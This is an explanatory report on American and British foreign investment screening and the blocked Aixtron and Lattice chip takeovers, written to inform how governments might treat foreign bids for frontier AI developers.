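# Blocked semiconductor takeovers and what they suggest about foreign bids for AI developers

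## How governments review and block foreign takeovers

In foreign investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of companies in its country and decides whether to allow them, attach conditions, block them or reverse them. The usual ground is national security, which the laws mostly leave undefined. Governments often review purchases of semiconductor companies because chips are used in weapons, telephone networks and data centers. Between 2016 and 2026, American presidents blocked or reversed foreign purchases involving Aixtron, a German maker of chip-making machines; Lattice and Qualcomm, two American chip designers; and the chip business of Emcore, a small American manufacturer. In 2022, the British government ordered the buyer of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, to sell most of what it had bought. In April 2026, China reversed the American company Meta's purchase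 of Manus, an AI developer.

There is no public record of a foreign buyer making a hostile bid for a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A hostile bid is an attempt to take over a company against its board's wishes, usually through an offer to shareholders or a vote to replace directors. Most of the evidence about how a government would respond to such a bid comes from the few blocked semiconductor takeovers, which are the closest cases. Understanding those cases requires knowing the law behind them, most of which is American.

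### Whom the American rules cover

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of US companies. It dates from 1975 and did little more than observe foreign investment in its early years. In 1988 Congress gave the President the power to stop a foreign takeover by adding Section 721 to the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. CFIUS investigates deals, negotiates over them and makes recommendations, but only the President can prohibit one.

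Section 721 mainly concerns purchases that could give a "foreign person" control of a US business, and both "foreign person" and "control" are broader terms than they sound. A foreign person is a foreign national, government or entity, or any entity that one of them controls, so a Delaware company under foreign control still counts. *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that a company organized under foreign law generally counts as foreign only if its principal place of business is also outside the United States. If the company has told any government that its headquarters are abroad, for example for tax purposes, CFIUS presumes that they are.

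Control means the power to decide important matters of a company, through shares, board seats, contracts or other means. It has no minimum percentage, so a minority stake can be enough. Holdings of 10% or less of the votes are exempt, but only if the investor is purely passive. An investor who buys 9% while planning to replace the board does not qualify, which matters for hostile bids because they often start with a small stake.

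CFIUS can review a takeover even if the target is not American. For example, it can review a French company's purchase of a German one if the German company has a subsidiary or even a small marketing office in the United States. CFIUS also makes the initial decision about whether it has jurisdiction, and courts defer to it. Latham & Watkins advises clients to assume that close questions about jurisdiction will be decided in CFIUS's favor.

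### What the 2018 reform added

Before the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA), filing with CFIUS was voluntary, and the committee could not review investments that fell short of control. The Aixtron, Lattice and Qualcomm cases all date from that period. FIRRMA made some filings mandatory and extended review to some non-controlling investments.

CFIUS can now review some investments that do not give the foreign investor control. The target must work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The investor must also get access to non-public technical information, a board seat or observer role, or a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

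FIRRMA also made some filings mandatory, at least 30 days before closing. The parties must file if a foreign government holds 49% or more of the investor and the investor is taking 25% or more of a company in one of those sensitive fields. They must also file if the target makes or develops a critical technology that it would need an American license to export to the buyer. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the mandatory filings and the rules on non-controlling stakes, but CFIUS can still review deals that give them control.

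Congress defined "critical technologies" mainly by using existing export control lists, which cover munitions, sensitive dual-use goods, nuclear equipment, and dangerous pathogens and toxins. The definition also includes "emerging and foundational" technologies, a class the government can add to. The duty to file therefore depends on whether an agency has listed the product. But the government can review a deal even when no filing is required, because Section 721 covers any foreign purchase of control over a US business, whatever the business makes.

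### The course of a review

A review normally starts with a filing that the buyer and target prepare together. A hostile bid disrupts this because the target's board opposes the deal. The parties can submit either a declaration, which is short and free and gets an answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which carries a fee of up to $300,000 for the largest deals. CFIUS may clear the deal based on the declaration, but it may also ask for a full notice, in which case the parties have lost a month. It asked for a full notice after 36 of the 140 declarations in 2025, according to its annual report to Congress for that year.

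Most filings are still voluntary, and parties make them because clearance brings a "safe harbor", meaning that neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen the deal unless someone misstated a material fact or broke the conditions. An unfiled deal has no such protection, and CFIUS can review it at any time. CFIUS staff look for these non-notified transactions in press reports, commercial databases, tips from the public and classified reporting. In 2025 they found thousands of candidates, examined 90 more closely, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

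Once CFIUS accepts a notice, a clock starts:

| Stage | Time limit | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | Clearance, or a move to investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, conditions, withdrawal or referral |
| President | 15 days | The President lets the deal proceed, suspends it or prohibits it |

Together, these stages take at most 120 days. Hard cases take longer because the parties can withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the timeline. The parties must request this and CFIUS must approve it, but CFIUS often suggests it when the investigation is about to run out and the two sides are still negotiating conditions. If CFIUS is concerned about what might happen before it finishes, it can impose interim measures that restrict or freeze the transaction. It did so for two of the notices filed in 2025.

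Negotiations are over mitigation, meaning binding conditions that the government accepts instead of blocking the deal. CFIUS reports that the conditions it used in 2025 included barring the transfer of particular intellectual property or technical information to the buyer, keeping facilities in the United States, isolating computer networks, guaranteeing supply to the government and putting a government-approved director on the board. A proxy agreement goes furthest, because the foreign owner keeps the economic interest but someone acceptable to CFIUS exercises the owner's governance rights. Mitigation arrangements last for years, and CFIUS was monitoring 234 of them at the end of 2025.

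If CFIUS concludes that no conditions would be enough, or the parties refuse the conditions it proposes, it can refer the case to the President. Most parties abandon the deal before CFIUS does so.

### What the President must find

Section 721 allows the President to suspend or prohibit a deal only after making two findings. There must be credible evidence that leads the President to believe that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security. And other laws must not, in the President's judgment, provide adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the problem. (The second finding leaves aside the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a broad sanctions law, so its existence is no obstacle.)

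Because the first finding says "might", the President does not need to show that the buyer has done anything wrong or plans to. Credible evidence about what the buyer could do with the company is enough. A President who wants to make the second finding will seldom struggle to either. Export controls already restrict the shipment of sensitive technology abroad, but an owner who withholds money from a research program, or closes the only factory that makes a part the Pentagon needs, breaks no export rule.

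Before a case gets that far, CFIUS has to carry out a risk analysis, which its regulations divide into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is whether the buyer has the intention and ability to do harm. Vulnerability is whatever about the target's business leaves national security exposed. Consequence is the damage that would follow if the buyer exploited that vulnerability. If a Canadian pension fund and a company with ties to a rival's military both wanted the same designer of radar chips, the vulnerability would be the same but the threat would differ, so the pension fund's deal may clear in weeks while the other fails.

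The size of the deal does not matter in this analysis. There is no minimum value, and a financially minor product line can decide the case, as it did with Emcore, whose chip business had sold for $2.9 million. Section 721 also lists factors for CFIUS to weigh, including the effect on American technological leadership in areas that bear on national security. The President or CFIUS may also consider any other factor they find appropriate.

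### What a court can review

Section 721 states that the President's actions and findings are not subject to judicial review. Only one company has got far in testing that.

In 2012, Ralls Corporation, a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects near a US Navy installation in Oregon without seeking clearance beforehand. According to Justia's summary of *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), CFIUS issued temporary orders that restricted the company's access to the sites and stopped construction. On September 28, 2012, President Obama prohibited the purchase and ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls sued, and a federal district court dismissed the case.

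In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit revived Ralls's claim that the government had taken its property without due process of law. The court said that only the President could decide whether the wind farms threatened national security, but that courts could review the procedure leading to that decision. It found no clear and convincing evidence that Congress had meant to bar courts from hearing such constitutional claims. The judges held that a buyer in Ralls's position must receive notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence before the President decides. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a law firm's note from the week of the ruling, described this as the first time an American appeals court had required the government to show any of its evidence in such a case.

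This protection is limited. The buyer sees only the unclassified part of the file, and in a national security case the classified part may be the part that matters. The President can hear the buyer's rebuttal and sign the same order again. The court also relied on the fact that Ralls had completed its purchase and owned the projects outright under Oregon law. Most hostile bidders have not yet bought anything when the government steps in, so they would have a harder time showing that it took property from them.

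Later litigation has favored the government. In 2020 Suirui International, the Hong Kong subsidiary of a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems, whose hardware and software are used in American military and critical infrastructure systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). President Trump ordered Suirui to sell in July 2025. The order allowed 120 days, the Department of Justice wrote in its complaint, and CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026. Suirui still had not sold, so the department sued, bringing its first case to enforce an order under Section 721. The district court rejected the parent company's due process arguments and granted a preliminary injunction. Under the injunction, a receiver takes control of Jupiter until the sale is complete, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter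 Out of Orbit* (2026). Suirui and Jupiter appealed in May 2026. Unless they win, a buyer that ignores a divestment order (an order to sell what it has already bought) can expect to lose control of the company to a receiver until the sale.

### The British system

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) took effect in January 2022. The Investment Security Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office, handles the filings, and a minister decides whether to clear a deal, impose conditions or block it. There is no separate stage at which the head of government takes over.

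The UK requires notification in 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026), a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval when its shares or votes in a company in one of these sectors pass 25%, pass 50% or reach 75%, or when it gains the power to pass or block shareholder resolutions. A purchase completed without approval is legally void. In the United States, by contrast, a buyer who skips a mandatory CFIUS filing risks a fine and a forced sale, but owns the company until the government acts.

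In March 2026 the government announced that it would revise the list of sectors. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), it plans to give semiconductors their own category and narrow the AI category to exclude "off-the-shelf" systems for ordinary business tasks. In July, HSF Kramer (2026) still expected the legislation to come into force only when the parliamentary timetable allowed.

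Outside the 17 sectors, notification is voluntary, but the minister can "call in" a deal for full assessment whether or not anyone notified it. This power covers purchases of assets as well as companies, and it extends to stakes that give the buyer only material influence over a company's policy. The minister generally has five years from completion to call in a deal, but only six months once the government learns of it. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify and did not. The Act also covers deals that closed before it took effect, as far back as November 12, 2020, which is why it applied to the 2021 purchase of Newport Wafer Fab.

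During the assessment, the minister can issue an interim order to stop the parties from taking the deal further. The assessment ends with either clearance or a final order, which imposes conditions on the acquisition, blocks it or reverses it. To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied that the deal creates a risk to national security and must reasonably consider the remedy necessary and proportionate. Unlike Section 721, the Act does not shield these judgments from the courts, but the challenge over Newport Wafer Fab showed that judges give ministers wide discretion.

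### How often governments intervene

Outright blocks are rare in both countries. The table shows the American figures for full notices, from the latest CFIUS annual report, published in August 2026.

| | 2025 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 207 | 2,263 |
| Went to investigation | 114 (55%) | 1,261 (56%) |
| Withdrawn | 61 (29%) | 555 (25%) |
| Presidential decisions | 2 (1%) | 9 (0.4%) |

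Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS found no workable conditions or the parties would not accept the ones it proposed. CFIUS adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 notices, about 12%. It cleared 15 of those deals on the basis of a mitigation agreement. Most of the rest were abandoned or prohibited, and the conditions addressed the remaining risk.

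These percentages understate the share of deals that end in mitigation, abandonment or prohibition, because a deal that the parties withdraw and file again counts as two notices. *CFIUS at 50* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026) estimates that the 207 notices came from about 170 transactions, which would put the share at about 16%. CFIUS records a presidential decision under the year the review began, so the Emcore order, which President Trump signed in January 2026, is one of the two decisions counted for 2025.

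Chip companies are involved in a much larger share of presidential decisions than of filings. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components accounted for 37 of the 649 notices from 2023 to 2025, while four of the nine presidential decisions in the ten-year table involved chip companies (Aixtron, Lattice, Qualcomm and Emcore). Nine decisions are too few to calculate a meaningful rate.

*NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (Clifford Chance, 2026) summarizes British figures from a government report of July 2026. In the year to March 2026, the Investment Security Unit received 1,324 notifications, and the government called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. It made nine final orders, down from 17 the year before. Eight allowed deals with conditions and one blocked a deal. The median time from notification to final order was 122 working days, or nearly six months.

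The NSI Act also applies to British buyers, who accounted for 52% of the call-ins and five of the nine final orders. Buyers with links to China were involved in 30% of call-ins and three final orders. CFIUS reviews only foreign buyers, so British and American intervention rates are not very comparable.

### What an earlier block is worth as a precedent

No binding precedents exist on whether a given purchase threatens national security, although lawyers and journalists often call these cases precedents. In the strict legal sense, a precedent is a higher court's decision that a judge must follow on the same point. *Ralls* is one, but only on procedure. CFIUS maintains that each outcome depends on the facts of the case, and the bar on judicial review prevents courts from ever building up a body of rulings on national security threats.

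Governments also give little explanation for their decisions. By law, CFIUS must keep what the parties tell it confidential, including the fact that they filed. The President must announce a decision publicly, but the order can give only the finding that the statute requires. In the order on Jupiter Systems, the President found that the purchase "threatens to impair the national security of the United States", which is the wording of Section 721. In Britain, ministers must publish a notice when they have made a final order. *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (UK government, 2022) notes that they need not publish anything about an individual deal before then.

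A block may not be final, even for the deal it concerns. In January 2025, President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying U.S. Steel. After the change of president, CFIUS reviewed the deal again, and the purchase went ahead under a mitigation agreement. Kirkland & Ellis reasonably warns against treating such an unusual case as a template. But if one administration can reverse another on the same deal within months, an order from 2016 cannot bind decisions made in 2026.

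An earlier block can prove that a government is able to use a power in practice. The Jupiter order, for example, showed that a purchase is not safe just because it closed five years ago. A block also gives some evidence of what worries officials, and that evidence is stronger when different administrations act on the same worry. Advisers take past blocks into account, so a block also affects deals that officials never review. Kirkland & Ellis, for instance, read the Emcore order as a sign that CFIUS will pay attention to sales of parts of a company as well as whole companies. That may well be right, but a single order is much better evidence that the government can do something than that it will do it again.

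Published orders lean toward completed deals and buyers who refuse to give in. *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (Dechert, 2026) notes that in 2025 seven notices ended in abandonment over security concerns and two ended in a presidential order, both against buyers who had already completed the purchase. A buyer who has not yet paid can walk away when CFIUS objects, but one who already owns the company has much more to lose by giving in. If a buyer gives up after a private warning, the only public record may be its inclusion in CFIUS's yearly totals.

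## Aixtron, 2016: blocking the American part of a German company

On December 2, 2016, President Obama prohibited a Chinese-backed buyer from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German company that makes machines for producing semiconductors. Six days later, the buyer's offer for all of Aixtron lapsed, although about four fifths of the staff worked outside the United States. The case helps show how far American review reaches into a foreign company with US operations, a question that would also arise for an AI developer based abroad.

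### Machines for growing crystals

Aixtron, based in Herzogenrath, near Aachen, is best known for equipment for metal-organic chemical vapor deposition, in which gases containing metal compounds flow over a hot wafer and react, leaving a thin crystalline layer on it. Chipmakers repeat the step with different gases to build the layers of a working device. The result depends on temperature, gas flow and timing, so experience with the process matters as well as the machine.

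These machines deposit materials including gallium nitride, which manufacturers use in LEDs. Gallium nitride also handles high power at high frequencies, which makes it suitable for radar and other military electronics. *President Obama Blocks Chinese Investment Fund's Acquisition of Aixtron* (Mortlock, Smith and Goheer, 2016) points to its use in weapon systems.

The Treasury gave an unusually specific reason for the block. As quoted in Semiconductor Today's *China's Grand Chip abandons acquisition of Aixtron* (2016), it cited the military uses of Aixtron's "overall technical body of knowledge and experience" and the US business's contribution to it. So officials were worried about what the whole company knew, not only what it made in California.

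### An agreed offer with state money behind it

Both of Aixtron's boards supported the takeover. A large customer had cut back an order, and several shareholders were suing the company over its financial disclosures, according to AVCJ's *China's Fujian Grand Chip offers USD751m for Aixtron*. On May 23, 2016, Aixtron signed an agreement with Grand Chip Investment, a German company that the buyers had set up for the takeover. In the offer it published in July, Grand Chip Investment (2016) bid €6.00 a share in cash, or about €670 million in total. The price per share was 50.7% above the average for the three months before the announcement.

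Grand Chip belonged to a Luxembourg holding company, which belonged to a Chinese partnership, Fujian Grand Chip Investment Fund. Zhendong Liu, a Chinese businessman, held 51% of the fund, and Xiamen Bohao Investment held the rest. How close Xiamen Bohao was to the state is unclear. According to Semiconductor Today, two private investors indirectly controlled it. Orrick's *Six Crucial Points About the Prohibition on Chinese Investors' Acquisition* (2016) adds that Xiamen's city government financed the company but reportedly owned none of it.

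The borrowed money had a clearer link to the state. Grand Chip Investment's *Schedule TO*, its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists a commitment letter that Sino IC Leasing signed four days before the announcement. It also lists a €500 million loan agreement with another lender, Xin Rong Leasing, which would have covered about three quarters of the price. Norton Rose Fulbright's *President Obama blocks proposed Chinese acquisition of controlling interest* connects Sino IC Leasing to a state-supported fund for developing China's chip industry. The Treasury cited this funding when it explained the block, according to Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016). So a private citizen's 51% stake did little to reassure officials about the state's role.

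Aixtron and Grand Chip Investment's *Business Combination Agreement* (2016) promised to keep Aixtron's existing technology in its current technology centers and its headquarters in Herzogenrath. But a government worried about know-how had little reason to rely on these promises. They were private and ran for three and a half years, and it would have been up to Aixtron to enforce them against its own majority owner. Grand Chip was also due to nominate four of the six members of Aixtron's supervisory board.

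The same agreement treated American approval as a separate risk. Grand Chip would owe Aixtron €25 million if the deal failed because German or Chinese approvals had not arrived by the end of 2016, but nothing if CFIUS refused.

### Germany clears the deal, then withdraws its clearance

The German economy ministry cleared the takeover on September 8, then withdrew the clearance and reopened its review. Aixtron learned of this late in the evening of October 21, according to its *Withdrawal of Clearance Certificate and reopening of review proceedings* (2016). The period for shareholders to accept the offer ended at midnight that day.

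The ministry gave its reasons in a letter to the buyer, which Grand Chip Investment (2016) summarized in a press release. According to the ministry, the government had information that Aixtron's know-how included security-related technologies, particularly for the defense sector, and that the takeover could reveal them. Matthias Machnig, the deputy economy minister, told a newspaper that the government had received "previously unknown security-related information", according to DW's *Aixtron sale stopped* (2016).

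That information probably came from the United States. The German business daily Handelsblatt reported that American intelligence services had warned Berlin about military uses of the technology, according to a Reuters story in Fortune (2016). Dechert (2016) also attributes the reopened review to concerns the US government passed on, though its lawyers may have relied on the same press reports. The timing is consistent with this, because CFIUS had been studying the deal for three months and had just asked for more time.

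The German government had wider power than the American one because it was reviewing the purchase of all of Aixtron, while American law covered only the US business. But the German government had not decided whether to prohibit the takeover when the offer lapsed, and its letter did not end the offer. German officials may have been glad to let the US government act first, although there is no direct evidence of that.

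### The American review and the order

CFIUS accepted the companies' joint notice on July 19, 2016. The initial review lasted 30 days, rather than today's 45, and a 45-day investigation followed. Shortly before that investigation was due to end, CFIUS asked the companies to withdraw and refile their notice. On October 3, CFIUS went straight into a second 45-day investigation.

On November 17, CFIUS told the companies that it still had national security concerns and did not believe that their proposed mitigation, or any other measure it had considered, could resolve them. It recommended that they abandon the entire transaction, according to Semiconductor Today (2016). They refused, and the case went to Obama, who took all 15 days the law allowed. Covington counts his order as the first time a president formally blocked a deal before it closed. The two earlier orders, including the one against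 Ralls, concerned purchases the buyers had already completed.

Obama made the two findings that Section 721 requires. The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of a Controlling Interest in Aixtron SE* (2016), names each owner up the chain, from the German bidder to Liu and Xiamen Bohao. It does not name the lenders. The order prohibited these purchasers from acquiring "Aixtron US", which it defined as three things:

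- Aixtron, Inc., the California subsidiary
- the shares in that subsidiary
- any asset of the German parent that served the subsidiary's American business, including US patents and patent applications

The order also prohibited substantially equivalent deals and any arrangement to get around it. The companies had 30 days to abandon the acquisition of Aixtron US and had to report to CFIUS every week until they did. Obama reserved the power to issue further orders about the purchasers, the US business or Aixtron itself.

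Geng Shuang, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the takeover "a normal commercial activity" and said he hoped outsiders would not interfere politically. Another spokesman, Lu Kang, objected after the order, Mortlock and colleagues note. The Treasury said the decision concerned only this deal and was not a judgment on other investment from China. An earlier decision gives that some support. In August, CFIUS had cleared a Chinese state company's $43 billion purchase of Syngenta, a Swiss maker of pesticides and seeds, as AFP pointed out in *US moves to block Chinese purchase of German tech firm Aixtron* (2016). American jurisdiction over a foreign company therefore did not automatically lead to a block, even when the Chinese state owned the buyer.

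### What the order did and what the offer's terms did

In *Tender Offer by Grand Chip Investment GmbH*, a notice to investors on December 3, 2016, Aixtron argued that the order was limited to its US business and did not prohibit Grand Chip from buying Aixtron's shares.

This reading of the text was correct but did not help much. Whoever bought a majority of the German parent would also control the California subsidiary. The order prohibited indirect acquisitions too, so Grand Chip could not have completed the takeover as planned without breaching it. Grand Chip could buy only a non-controlling stake unless the US business left the group first.

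The offer's terms ended the rest of the deal. Under German law, a voluntary takeover offer can carry conditions, and the bidder pays for the shares only after all of them are met, according to Mayer Brown's *Public Takeovers in Germany* (2025). Grand Chip had made clearance by CFIUS or the President one of its conditions. The order meant this condition had failed, as LEDinside's *Grand Chip Investment Drops Aixtron Acquisition Deal* explains. On December 8, Grand Chip announced that the offer had lapsed. The last amendment to its *Schedule TO* confirms that it bought no shares.

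Without that condition in its offer, Grand Chip might have had to pay for the shares that investors had tendered, even though the order prohibited it from acquiring the American business that came with them. The agreement with Aixtron let Grand Chip waive conditions where the law permitted, but a waiver would not have lifted the President's order.

### Could the buyer have left the American business out?

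The obvious way around the order was for Aixtron to sell its US business to someone else and for Grand Chip to buy the rest. Analysts raised this possibility within days, according to The Star's *Aixtron could revive takeover despite US block* (2016). The US business employed 136 of Aixtron's 713 staff and brought in about a fifth of its sales, so most of the company would have been left.

Grand Chip may have had to accept a carve-out of Aixtron's US business if CFIUS had offered one. It had promised to accept any American mitigation that reduced Aixtron's sales by less than 27.5%, and losing the US business would probably have fallen below that limit. CFIUS instead recommended abandoning the whole transaction. Neither the order nor Grand Chip's filings show whether anyone proposed a carve-out, but CFIUS had good reason not to, because it was worried about the knowledge of the entire company.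 A buyer of Herzogenrath and Aixtron's British center in Cambridge would have obtained much of that knowledge without owning the office in Sunnyvale, California.

A carve-out would also have faced practical problems. Grand Chip's conditions had to be met by February 28, 2017, less than three months after the order. Aixtron would have had to find a buyer for the US business by then, and a foreign buyer might have needed its own CFIUS review. The order covered US patents, so the sale would have had to include those as well as the subsidiary. The German review was also still open, and the German government could have prohibited the purchase of the remaining company.

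Aixtron sold part of its Sunnyvale operation in 2017. CFIUS cleared the sale of a product line for making memory chips to a South Korean company, as Evertiq's *CFIUS approves the sale of Aixtron's memory product line* reported. This shows that at least some of the US business could be sold separately. It is weaker evidence of what CFIUS would have accepted in 2016, because the technology and the buyer's nationality were different.

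### How much power a local subsidiary gives a government

The United States could stop Grand Chip only from acquiring Aixtron's American business. The whole deal collapsed because Grand Chip had made its offer conditional on American clearance and did not make another. The case therefore does not show that a government can stop a takeover abroad just because the target has a subsidiary on its territory.

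A government has the most leverage over a foreign takeover when the buyer needs the target's local subsidiary and cannot easily separate it from the rest of the company. Aixtron met both conditions fairly well. Sunnyvale was one of its three main technology centers, and a buyer without the US patents would have had a harder time doing business in the American market. If CFIUS has jurisdiction only because of a small sales office, the buyer could close the office or leave it out of the purchase. If the target exports to the United States but has no business there, the President has nothing to block under Section 721.

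The approach would also fail against a buyer who mainly wants know-how that the company holds elsewhere. Such a buyer could make an offer that does not depend on CFIUS clearance, complete the purchase and then sell the US business when ordered to. By then it would have access to the foreign laboratories and their staff. The President could punish violations within reach of American law, but an order to sell a California subsidiary would still leave the buyer with access to the know-how in Germany.

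To protect that knowledge, Washington needed Germany's help, and it seems to have sought it through intelligence warnings rather than through Section 721. Germany was an ally with its own power to review the deal, and it was willing to reopen a decision it had made only six weeks earlier. If Germany had wanted the sale to go ahead, the American order could still have denied the buyer a fifth of the business, but a determined buyer might have accepted that loss.

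## Lattice, 2017: a Chinese-funded buyer incorporated in the United States

On September 13, 2017, President Trump blocked the sale of Lattice Semiconductor, a chip designer in Portland, Oregon, to Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm in Palo Alto, California. Lattice's board had agreed to the $1.3 billion offer, and Lattice was to merge with a Delaware corporation. But all the money came from an investment company owned by Chinese state enterprises. A foreign government could try to buy an American AI developer through a similar fund, so it matters whom CFIUS treated as the buyer and why.

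### How a Chinese bid became a Californian one

Lattice is known for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). Most chips leave the factory with a fixed function, but an FPGA contains many small logic circuits that the customer connects by loading a configuration onto the chip. The same kind of chip can therefore process video in a television or signals in a radar, and engineers can change its function later.

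According to Lattice Semiconductor's *Schedule 14A* (2017), the document that asked shareholders to approve the deal, Chinese investors began approaching the company in June 2015. Lattice's bankers also contacted American companies, but most were not interested and one offered a much lower price. Lattice wanted a Chinese buyer to pay it a fee if CFIUS refused the deal, but none agreed.

In August 2016, one interested investor, China Reform Fund Management, represented by Benjamin Chow, offered $8.30 a share. The next day, Chow said he might leave to start a private equity fund with money from China Venture Capital Fund Corporation (CVCF), an affiliate of his employer. Less than three weeks later, his new fund, Canyon Bridge, offered the same price.

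The bidder probably changed partly because of CFIUS. In July, China Reform Fund Management had proposed approaching CFIUS jointly with Lattice. Canyon Bridge instead proposed that they first work out whether they needed clearance. In its memo *President Trump Blocks Sale of Lattice Semiconductor to Private Equity Fund* (2017), the law firm Simpson Thacher infers that the parties chose the new structure to make it harder for CFIUS to find foreign control. The parties still met CFIUS officials in October, before signing, and made clearance a condition of the deal.

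Lattice and Canyon Bridge signed the deal on November 3, 2016, at a price about 30% above Lattice's last close. Canyon Bridge put $58.75 million in escrow. Lattice could claim that money if the other conditions were met and Canyon Bridge still failed to complete the purchase, even if Chinese government action was what prevented it. If CFIUS refused to approve the deal, Lattice would get nothing.

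### Three reviews and an appeal to the President

The companies notified CFIUS in December 2016. That month, more than 20 members of Congress asked the Treasury Secretary to block the deal, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Lattice Semiconductor's *Form 8-K* (2017), a stock market filing from March, reports that holders of about 78% of all shares voted for the merger.

According to the same filing, the companies had withdrawn and refiled their notice to allow more time for talks. They did so again in June, and Lattice Semiconductor's *Form 8-K* (2017) from that month shows that they also moved the deadline for completing the merger from August 1 to September 30.

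At the end of August, CFIUS told the companies that it would recommend a block. Lattice and Canyon Bridge let the case go to the President instead of abandoning the deal or filing a fourth notice. Another 75-day review would have run past their September deadline. *CFIUS*, a client alert from the law firm White & Case (Jalinous, Mildorf and Schomig, 2017), suggests that the parties thought they had little to lose and hoped Trump might overrule the committee.

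The companies had some reason to hope Trump would approve the deal. He had been in office less than eight months and had not yet decided a CFIUS case, and Lattice had promised to double its American workforce from 350 to 700. Its chief executive described the plan as growing American jobs "with someone else's money". But Wilson Sonsini notes that presidents had always followed CFIUS when it recommended a block, and Trump did too. His order was the fourth presidential block since 1988.

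The order gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal. Lattice terminated the agreement the same day, and neither side owed the other a fee, according to Lattice Semiconductor's *Form 8-K* (2017) on the termination.

### The owners named in the order

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* (2017), lists six "Purchasers":

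| Purchaser | Legal home | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Canyon Bridge Merger Sub, Inc. | Delaware | Due to merge with Lattice |
| Canyon Bridge Acquisition Company, Inc. | Delaware | Parent company of Merger Sub |
| Canyon Bridge Capital Investment Limited | Cayman Islands | Parent company of Merger Sub |
| Canyon Bridge Fund I, LP | Delaware | The private equity fund |
| Yitai Capital Limited | Hong Kong | The fund's limited partner |
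| China Venture Capital Fund Corporation Limited (CVCF) | China | Yitai's parent company |

Three of the six are Delaware entities, including the one that would have merged with Lattice. US registration did not protect them, because the test under Section 721 is foreign control. The same rule later applied to the buyer of Emcore's chip business, also a US-incorporated company under Chinese control.

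The order's title names CVCF as the acquirer and does not mention Canyon Bridge. The list of purchasers also omits Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, the Palo Alto firm that managed the fund, and its founders, Chow and Raymond Bingham, an American technology executive. So the order treats the Chinese investor as the real buyer, rather than the Californians who were supposed to make the decisions.

In a private equity fund, limited partners supply the money and normally leave decisions to the manager. Simpson Thacher reports that Canyon Bridge's owners and managers were said to be Americans, so Americans would formally have kept control of Lattice. The order finds that the purchasers might threaten national security "through exercising control" of Lattice, but it does not explain how a limited partner would exercise that control.

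Simpson Thacher's best guess is that CFIUS looked at who would receive the profits. Chinese state enterprises were entitled to almost all of them, so CFIUS may have concluded that those enterprises had decisive influence over the manager in practice. Other facts support that conclusion. Yitai was the fund's only limited partner and was due to provide the whole purchase price, and Lattice was the manager's first announced deal, so the manager was not in a good position to defy Yitai. Chow had also begun negotiating the deal while working for CVCF's affiliate. China's National Development and Reform Commission, a state planning agency, also approved the merger, as MCADCafe's *Merger Agreement Approved by Shareholders of Lattice Semiconductor* reports.

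The order names no owner above CVCF, but Lattice told its shareholders that CVCF's investors were state-owned enterprises. Reuters used Chinese corporate filings to trace the money through a holding company, China Reform Holdings, to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fortune published the findings in *Chinese Government Money Helped Canyon Bridge Acquire U.S. Chip Maker* (2016), less than four weeks after the deal was announced. The order still covers these higher owners, because it also prohibits equivalent deals through the purchasers' "ultimate foreign person beneficial owners".

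### The four stated reasons

The White House gave four reasons for the block in a statement that accompanied the order. This is more than the law requires, although the statement included the words "among other things", so the White House may have had other reasons.

The first concern in the statement is the possible transfer of intellectual property to the foreign buyer. Lattice had no factories of its own, so a buyer would mainly have been paying for its designs, patents and engineers. An owner can move designs abroad more easily than a factory, and would still know the designs if later ordered to sell the company.

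The next reason is the Chinese government's role in supporting the deal. It is the only one of the four that concerns the buyer, and the public evidence for it is strong because state enterprises were behind all of the funding. Reuters found that China Reform Holdings had described itself in an annual report as positioned to invest in "strategic emerging industries related to national security". That made it harder to present the purchase as an ordinary financial investment.

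The statement also cites the importance to the US government of a sound semiconductor supply chain, but does not specify what might go wrong. A hostile owner could cut off supplies or hide a flaw in a design, even if the company owned no factories.

The last reason, the government's own use of Lattice products, seems to conflict with one of the main points in the company's favor. In November 2016, Reuters reported that Lattice did not sell chips to the US military, although its two biggest rivals, Xilinx and Intel's Altera, made chips used in military technology. According to a later Reuters story carried by the Lincoln Daily News, Lattice itself said that it "no longer" sold to the military.

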